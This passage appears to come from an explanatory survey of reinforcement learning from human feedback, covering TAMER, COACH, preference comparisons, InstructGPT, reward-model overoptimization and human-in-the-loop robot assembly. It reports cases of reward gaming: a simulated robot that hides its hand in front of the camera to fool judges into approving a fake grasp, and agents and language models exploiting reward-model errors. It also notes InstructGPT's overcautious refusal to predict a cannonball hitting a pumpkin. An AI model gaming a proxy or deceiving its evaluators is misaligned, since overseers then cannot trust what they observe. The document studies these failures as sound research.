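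Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. In their first paper, Knox and Stone could only guess at what limited the agent. Some of the stronger methods also used a weighted sum of features, so the features probably weren't the obstacle. They suspected the small corrections after each signal, since Q-learning makes similar corrections and also does badly at Tetris. A weighted sum might also be able to rank placements well enough for excellent play but not to reproduce a person's judgments of them. The trainers may also have limited the agent, because few people could tell which placement will help thousands of lines later. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to tasks whose states take far more numbers to describe.

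Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. Knox and Stone compared these agents with one that used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and that they had tuned for performance over 20 attempts. The human-trained agents did better on average for the first five attempts and about equally well after that. The agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent, so the quality of the teaching mattered, but the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

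In both experiments, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the highest score. The agents learned without a reward function, but because the score already specified the task, the experiments mostly test whether approval speeds up learning.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both the fast early learning of human feedback and the better final performance of learning from the task's own reward. They describe human feedback as "rich yet flawed" and the task's reward as "poor yet flawless". The reward is poor because it comes rarely and late. It is flawless only in the sense that it defines the task, and it can still fail to match what the designers want, as it did in the boat race.

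They used the predictions of TAMER agents that people had already trained to help a Sarsa agent learn Mountain Car from its usual reward. They compared eight ways of doing this. One adds the TAMER prediction to the reward, and another uses it for potential-based shaping. A third lets the TAMER agent choose every action at first, then with a probability that falls by 2% after each attempt at the hill. The TAMER agent makes about half the choices after 34 attempts and fewer than 2% after 200. Because the human influence fades, the task's reward eventually determines which policy is best.

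Several of the combinations did better than either TAMER or Sarsa alone. Citing Knox and Stone's later work, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) report in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* that human feedback generally helps more when it influences the choice of action than when it changes the agent's estimates directly. The 2010 experiments didn't include Tetris, where Sarsa had cleared only about 30 lines a game, so they don't show whether the combination would improve peak performance there.

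### Adding up the praise

The corridor agent with a bonus for every forward step did best by never finishing. Praise that an agent adds up as ordinary reward can have the same effect, even if the trainer also disapproves of every step back. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal five steps away and −0.5 for each step away from it, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns

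1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

and then the praise stops. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505, for the first pair of steps. Each later pair is worth 0.99² times the one before, so the total is

0.505 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25

The trainer's feedback on every single step is correct, yet the agent gets the most praise by never arriving.

The trainer could prevent this by disapproving more strongly, but the penalty for each step away would have to be about 0.97, almost as large as the reward for a step forward. The designer could instead add a reward for reaching the goal, which would have to be nearly 24. A TAMER agent doesn't have this problem because it compares only the immediate signals, +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, but it depends on a trainer who can foresee the consequences of each action. Knox and Stone acknowledge that TAMER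 might need changes for tasks where the trainer can't see some of the behaviour or where its results come late.

### What people use rewards for

Real trainers also use rewards for other purposes. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied this with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. Players could give the robot positive and negative rewards, but not instructions. A Q-learning algorithm controlled the robot and added the players' rewards to the game's own. According to the website CogSci Summaries, 17 of the 18 participants taught the robot to bake the cake on its own. Adding up praise evidently doesn't always lead to endless loops, perhaps because people change their feedback when they see something going wrong.

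A standard reward follows a fixed rule and evaluates what has already happened, but the players' rewards did not consistently do either. *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) reports that people adjusted their behaviour as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that players also gave rewards to steer the robot's next action. For example, the designers let players attach a reward to an object as feedback, but Koert and colleagues note that players used it for guidance. If a player rewards a bowl to get the robot to pick it up, a Q-learning algorithm credits whatever the robot has just done.

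Players may also have used rewards just to encourage the robot. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal point out in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that people use positive and negative feedback differently, so a negative signal isn't simply the opposite of praise.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) changed the learner to suit its teachers. They gave people a separate channel for guidance, made the robot's behaviour show more of its learning process, and had it respond to errors, for example by undoing an action after negative feedback. In a second study, the robot with the guidance channel learned significantly better on several measures. Players still did the same kind of work, but the algorithm no longer treated their advice about the next action as feedback on the last one.

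### Praise that depends on how good the learner is

Trainers also tend to raise their standards. A parent may applaud a toddler's first wobbly steps but wouldn't applaud the same steps a year later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), by MacGlashan and colleagues, proposes that people judge an action relative to how the learner currently behaves. Reinforcement learning already has a measure of this kind, the advantage:

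A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows that policy.

Suppose a robot chooses between a bad action worth 0, a middling one worth 5 and a good one worth 10, in a task that ends after one action. At first it picks the bad action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so its average is 1.5. The middling action's advantage, which is its value minus that average, is 3.5, so it deserves praise. Later the robot picks the good action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its average is now 8.5, and the middling action's advantage is −3.5. A trainer who praises the middling action at first and criticises it later is consistent by this measure.

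Their algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) uses rewards to estimate how much better or worse than usual they were. COACH uses the person's feedback in place of the critic. After each signal f, it changes the settings of the policy, θ, as follows:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

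The last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, so praise raises the action's probability and disapproval lowers it. Once the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is 0, and the trainer can stop praising it without undoing what the agent has learned. A Q-learning agent that treated praise as its reward would lower its estimate of that action's value as the trainer stopped praising it.

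Some evidence suggests that people judge this way. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes an experiment in which people watched a series of good, average and bad policies and gave feedback that depended on what they had seen before. It also describes a trainer using COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, several behaviours, including navigating and following.

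COACH still needs an adjustment for the trainer's reaction time. A delay of 0.2 seconds suited the original experiments, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used just over a second in a different setting with different trainers. A more serious problem is that people may not judge by advantage at all. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, using feedback based on the task's reward, on whether the action matches a target policy, or on the action's advantage. They found that COACH could perform suboptimally with all three, even though it was designed for advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

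### When the trainer is wrong

All these methods assume that the trainer basically knows the task. Koert and colleagues designed a robot task in which people were likely to give some bad advice. A robot arm had to sort objects into two boxes by weight, but nobody told the 20 participants the rule, and the objects' colours suggested a different one.

The system keeps one table of ordinary Q-learning estimates and another that counts the person's suggestions and feedback for each action. A number β, which Koert and colleagues call the robot's self-confidence, determines how much weight each table gets. β starts at 0, so the robot relies on the person's advice whenever that advice favours some actions over others. After an initial period, β rises by a fixed amount per attempt, so the robot relies more and more on its own estimates. If the person suggests an action that contradicts those estimates,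 the robot questions the suggestion with probability β, but the person can still insist.

Human input sped up learning even when some of it was wrong. But some participants were unwilling to accept the robot's suggestions or have it question theirs, especially if they didn't understand how it learned or why it disagreed. They had some reason to be wary. β followed a schedule the researchers set in advance and didn't measure whether the robot was right, so the robot could question a correct instruction merely because it had been practising for a while. Because the study had only 20 participants, Koert and colleagues regard their results as tendencies.

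They also tested how much correct advice helps in a simulation of another task, preparing a cocktail. When a program suggested the right action every time, the robot learned up to ten times faster. Correct feedback after each action helped slightly less.

### Reading disapproval from brain signals

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) try to replace key presses with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called the error-related potential. A neural network estimates the probability p that a two-second recording contains this response, and the robot receives a reward of 1 − p in addition to the rewards and penalties of its task.

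A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting four obstacles. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of tests with the EEG signal and 54% with a detailed reward that researchers had designed by hand. It never succeeded with a sparse reward for success and penalties for collisions. Kim and colleagues call the EEG signal comparable to the hand-designed reward, which seems generous given the 15-point gap, though the results varied widely.

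However, the EEG came from an existing dataset in which 12 people had watched a different robot, so it couldn't contain their opinions of the simulated arm's movements. The experiment is better evidence that learning can tolerate a noisy signal, since the network classified most people's recordings with 70% to 90% accuracy. The reward, 1 − p, is also never negative, so an arm that hovers in place without doing anything that looks like a mistake can keep earning almost 1 per step. As with spoken praise, the designers have to make finishing the task worth more.

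## A simulated backflip and a language model taught by comparisons

The people who trained Tetris agents were helping with a task that the game's score already defined. Many tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward function would have to turn sensor readings into a number that is high when the egg turns out well, and it isn't clear how to write one. Demonstrations don't always help either, because a robot's body may be nothing like a person's. But people can often tell which of two attempts is better, and this is the main argument that learning from them makes tasks easier to specify.

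### From pairs of clips to a reward

An Atari video game can take an agent thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could sit through pressing keys for approval. Christiano and colleagues therefore have people train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would judge a behaviour. The agent then practises against the model's predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

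1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers that they can't tell.
3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit the choices it has collected.

The reward model has to give every moment of a clip a number, but people supply only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores, connects the two:

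P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the first and second clips. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip depends only on the difference, R₁ − R₂. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

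Suppose the model gives one clip a total reward of 2 and another a total reward of 1, so it predicts a 73% chance that the person picks the first. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the penalty is 0.31. If they pick the second, it is 1.31, and training lowers the first clip's reward and raises the second's. After hundreds of choices, the model has learned what the preferred clips have in common.

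People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. If the model's total rewards for two clips differ by 10, a single mistake would add a penalty of 10 and distort the rewards it learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never goes above 95%, and the penalty for a surprising answer never exceeds about 3.

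To choose its questions, the system trains several reward models on different random samples of the choices. It asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. This is a crude way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### The backflip, the robots and the games

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the person saw roughly 45 minutes of that experience, or about 1%.

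The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. Their formula multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depends on the robot's height and two other quantities, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. It worked, but OpenAI calls the resulting flip a lot less elegant. This supports the specification argument, since the comparisons took less effort and produced better behaviour. However, the evidence comes from a single trick, and the researchers gave the feedback, wrote the formula and judged the result themselves.

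They taught two other behaviours this way. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars, although the game's score rewards overtaking them.

Christiano and colleagues also used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent, to measure how much information the comparisons carried. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and removed subtler clues, such as an episode ending when a robot falls over. Contractors made most of the comparisons, using a one- or two-sentence description of each task.

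On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. In benchmark runs, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons instead of a person. Human comparisons were usually at least half as informative as the program's, and at best equally informative. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the human comparisons were better, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

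With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success, which is a form of reward shaping. Comparisons can therefore speed up learning as well as specify the task.

The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on the program's choices matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout, although they improved a lot. Agents trained on the contractors' choices, with 5,500 comparisons per game, performed similarly or slightly worse. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

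In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained by contractors beat one that learned from the score with a similar algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Another algorithm, DQN, did about as well from the score alone, so human feedback wasn't the only way to solve this problem. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

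The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, or 30 minutes to five hours per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. At those prices, there was little point in reducing the number of comparisons much further.

### How experts write rewards by hand

Spending two hours on a reward for a backflip may be typical. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked at how researchers choose rewards for self-driving cars and found that, in all eight publications that described the process, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way.

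Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, write a reward function for a simple task. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

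The correct reward was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The participants were trying to maximise this measure, and the algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants tried to improve on it, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it arrives, and then it has to walk back to the water, receiving −1 on each step.

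Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only about 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time. Evidently, people can make this mistake even after a university course in reinforcement learning. People who train agents with praise make the same mistake when the agent treats the praise as ordinary reward.

The experiment also showed that a reward's success depends heavily on the algorithm that uses it. In one comparison, a reward function did well when the discount factor was 0.8 and badly when it was 0.99. Among participants whose final reward worked in at least the easy layouts, 68% had discarded an earlier one that did much better with some standard algorithm.

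Booth and colleagues tested one toy problem and didn't have anyone teach the agent by comparisons. Their results show that writing rewards is error-prone, but not that comparing clips would have gone better. Someone who watches two short clips may also prefer an agent that stays at the water to one that crosses the grid thirsty, especially since Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip. The reward model could then end up with much the same four numbers. But comparisons continue during training, so if the agent starts drinking forever, the person can see this in the next clips and object.

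### The same method applied to GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it responded with three more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used comparisons to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

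They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them through behaviour cloning on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains 6 comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model was trained on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula to give each complete response a single score. Finally, the language model generated responses to 31,000 prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores.

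During this last step, the model also paid a penalty for moving away from the version that had only imitated people. Its reward for a response was

score − β × ln(probability now / probability before)

If training makes a response eight times as likely, the penalty is about 2.1β. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably.

Contractors preferred responses from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The smaller model presumably contained less knowledge, so this is good evidence that GPT-3's problem was how its goal was specified. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of following instructions, so prompting alone could achieve some of the gain.

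The demonstrations also account for part of the improvement. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from demonstrations, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training, though this figure leaves out the contractors' work.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the contractors who trained it. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred its outputs at about the same rate as those who had. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of people whose data they were trained on 72% of the time and other people's choices 70% of the time.

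These figures are close to the limit set by human disagreement, because two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. They would agree at that rate if one response were always better and each contractor independently picked it 84% of the time. But some of the disagreement surely reflects different preferences, and one reward model can't satisfy both sides. Only one contractor judged most comparisons, so the training data usually couldn't show where people disagreed.

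The contractors weren't the model's users either. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they had to guess from the prompt what a user wanted, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to this group rather than to human values in general. InstructGPT is strong evidence that comparisons can specify a task, but it provides little evidence about adapting to individuals, for whom an average of other people's preferences may be wrong.

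Some of its faults probably came from the comparisons too. InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, and it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it was too cautious because they had told contractors to reward humility. The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, but they reduced this problem by mixing in text from GPT-3's original training.

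### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors, as the racing boat exploited its points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much this matters. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" model to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

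At first both scores rose. After a while the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n: the language model writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measure how far this moves the output from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gain in the gold score follows

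gain = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. The peak is at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
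| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the same formula with ln d in place of the second d.

They see two main causes. One is noise. If the reward model's errors vary as much as true quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Simple noise like this halves the gain but never makes responses worse, so the decline must come from something else, most likely responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in all its training examples, for instance, it may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

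Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Fresh comparisons should help more because they cover the new kinds of responses the agent has started to produce. DAgger's labels help an imitator for the same reason. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gain. This assumes that α and β stay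 the same from round to round, which they did not test.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality still rises and then falls with these methods, following the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

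Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more comparisons can buy. In their theoretical model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the original model can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40% if p is 1. The formula also implies that K should grow roughly with ln(pM), because optimising further risks exploiting errors without any prospect of a larger gain.

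Assuming independent draws is a drastic simplification, because real reward models learn general features that apply to many responses. The predicted growth still fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well. At that size, doubling the number of comparisons would raise the limit by less than 3%. A company that pays people to compare responses therefore gets much more value from the first few thousand comparisons than from the last few thousand.

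### Behaviour that fools the people judging it

In all these measurements, the judge is correct by definition, but real judges can miss things. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp on the screen, so people approved. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

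Other qualities don't appear on the screen. The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for using too much force in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tests because people can't see force in a video. On a real robot, too much force could wear out the motors, and comparing more clips wouldn't reveal it.

Text is often difficult to judge because the judge can't know what a response will lead to. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether responses were potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the responses. They also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked. A reward model trained on the remaining judgments has little data on the specialist questions where plausible mistakes are hardest to spot.

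### Replacing the people who compare

Comparisons may be unnecessary when a program can check the result, as the timer does in *CUDA-L1* and the software tests do in *What Broke & Why*. Such checks can be repeated easily and without fatigue. But people still had to close the timer's loopholes. When nearly every bug fix failed its tests, a person could in principle have said which of two failed fixes was closer to working, much as the contractors in Enduro rewarded a car that was catching up.

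Many requests have no such check. Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers and found that about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which are easier to evaluate automatically. The prompts date from 2022 or earlier, and the proportions have probably changed as people use language models for more programming.

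For open-ended text, another AI model can make the comparisons. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters made all 300,000 comparisons. People would have needed 250 to 420 hours to make that many, even at the speed of Christiano's contractors, who took three to five seconds to compare two clips. Reading two long answers about mathematics or code takes much longer.

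An AI judge still depends on people. The gold model that Gao and colleagues used was trained on rankings by InstructGPT's contractors. If it had also picked up their apparent preference for cautious answers, the smaller models would have learned that preference too. The experiment could not have revealed this, because it defined quality as the gold model's score. Someone who knows the subject would have to read the answers to find such a fault.

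## Robot arms that learn assembly with a person ready to take over

Anyone can see whether a memory card is in its slot, so a robot that assembles computers doesn't need an expert to judge its work. Inserting the card is the hard part, because most random movements press it against the edge of the slot or tilt it in the gripper, and a few could break it. Whitehead had assembly in mind when he argued that an agent without a teacher may search for an impractically long time.

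HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, lets a person take control of the arm whenever the learning goes badly. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes how the system learned twelve skills on real robots, mostly from camera images. The skills include installing parts on a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt over two pulleys.

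### Success defined by pictures

HIL-SERL uses a trained classifier for each task instead of a handwritten formula for success. The classifier is a neural network that looks at camera images and decides whether the task is complete. To collect examples, an operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction, and clicks its button when the task is done. About ten runs of ten seconds each provide 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and collecting them takes around five minutes. During training, the robot gets a reward only when the classifier detects success.

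The designers chose this sparse reward because rewards for partial progress take a long time to design and have to be redesigned for every task. Instead, they relied on human help to get the robot to its first successes.

The classifiers were right on 95% to 99% of test images, but even a small error rate matters because a learning robot shows the classifier a huge number of images. For the memory card, accuracy was 97% and an attempt could last 100 steps. If the classifier wrongly accepted 3% of unfinished states, independently at each step, about 95% of failed attempts would contain a false success. Real errors are not independent. They tend to occur in particular situations, which a robot can learn to seek out, as the boat did with its targets. When a classifier made such mistakes, the researchers recorded more images of the misleading cases and trained it on those too.

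The robot installed the memory card, a solid-state drive (SSD) and a USB cable one after another, and the computer then started up. This test did not involve the classifiers, and its result suggests that the pictures captured the real goal.

People still had to supply some of the reward in other ways. The designers added a small penalty for opening and closing the gripper unnecessarily. In one task, the robot had to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and a person judged the result of every attempt.

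### What the robot learns from a takeover

Before training starts, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The system stores these in a demonstration buffer and the robot's own experience in a second buffer, then draws half of each training batch from each. For the memory card, 20 demonstrations of at most 100 steps contain no more than 2,000 steps, while the robot's experience grew to 32,000. Ignoring corrections, each demonstrated step was therefore at least 16 times as likely to appear in a batch as a step from the robot's own experience by the end of training.

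The operator watches the robot practise and can take over at any moment with the SpaceMouse. The system stores the operator's steps in both buffers, but stores the robot's own steps before and after the takeover only in the second. Corrections therefore keep influencing training as the robot gathers more experience.

An imitation method such as DAgger would treat the operator's correction as the right answer and train the policy to copy it. HIL-SERL uses the correction as evidence of what happens when the arm moves that way. Like Q-learning, it estimates an action's value from the reward and the state that followed. It does this the same way whether the robot or the operator chose the action, which makes the learning off-policy. If the operator takes a clumsy detour to the slot, the robot learns that the detour works, but it can later find a shorter route and prefer it.

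The discount factor makes a faster success worth more. For the memory card task, γ was 0.97 and the robot acted ten times a second. An imitation policy took 8.3 seconds on average, and a success after that long is worth 0.97⁸³, or about 0.08, at the start. HIL-SERL averaged 4.8 seconds, which makes a success worth about 0.23. The imitation policy was trained to copy a person, and that training did not reward it for being faster than the person.

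At first the operator intervenes often to show ways of solving the task from different positions. Later a brief nudge is usually enough, and by the end of training the share of steps under human control falls to zero. Nobody schedules this decline in advance, but the operator can see how well the arm is doing. By contrast, the self-confidence number that Koert and colleagues gave their robot rose whether or not the robot had improved.

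This leaves a lot to the operator's judgement. The researchers found that the robot learned faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. A beginner trying to help might instead repeatedly guide the arm all the way to success. The researchers warn against this, especially early in training, because it makes the robot's value estimates too high and the learning unstable. Plausibly, the robot overrates the situations its mistakes lead to because those mistakes keep ending in success.

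Along with the operator, a low-level controller helps prevent damage. It limits how far the arm's target can be from its current position, which caps the force the arm can exert. This lets the robot try random movements near delicate parts without someone having to stop each one.

### Twelve skills without a failure

The researchers tested each skill 100 times, and HIL-SERL succeeded every time. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still pass such a test about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score on one skill doesn't rule out occasional failures, but all twelve skills passed.

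For ten of the skills, they compared the system with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when necessary instead of labelling every state. It had the same number of practice attempts and roughly as many corrections. These are seven of the ten:

| Skill | Training time, HIL-SERL (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
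|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| SSD | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| USB cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Top of IKEA shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handing over an object | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across all twelve skills. For two of them, whipping the Jenga block and flipping an object in a pan, the imitation baseline was plain behaviour cloning because corrections were impractical. HIL-SERL learned every skill except the timing belt in 1 to 2.5 hours.

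Such reliability matters most when a task requires several skills in sequence. The researchers had the robot assemble the whole IKEA shelf using three learned policies in a row, with two attempts allowed for each. The robot completed the shelf in all ten trials with HIL-SERL, and once with imitation learning.

To understand the difference, the researchers mapped where the robot's hand went as it learned to insert the memory card. Its paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while the imitation policy's paths stayed more spread out. To find the states where the choice of action mattered most, the researchers added random noise to the robot's action 100 times, by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and measured how much the estimated value changed. The value became more sensitive to these changes inside the funnel, so the robot had practised most in the places where a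 wrong move mattered more.

The robots also coped with some deliberate interference. When someone forced a gripper open, the robot picked the part up again. It could insert the memory card while the motherboard was moving, partly because it measured positions relative to its own hand instead of the table.

But these tests were narrow. The memory card's starting position varied by 4 centimetres in two directions and 6 degrees in rotation. The researchers didn't test the robots in cluttered surroundings, and every new skill required training from scratch.

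### Where corrections made the difference

The comparison with imitation shows the advantage of reinforcement learning, since both methods had human corrections. To find out what the corrections added, the researchers removed human help from HIL-SERL on three tasks:

| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard part | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
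| 20 demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human help, the robot learned nothing useful on any of the three tasks. This is the strongest evidence so far that a teacher can be essential on a physical task, although the reward was sparse and the comparison didn't include a better exploration method.

Only the two assembly tasks needed corrections. For the dashboard part, two arms have to lift a piece together, turn it and line up several pins at once. Even with 200 demonstrations, the robot didn't succeed, probably because the arms kept getting into positions that weren't in the demonstrations. A person who took over could show the robot how to get out of them.

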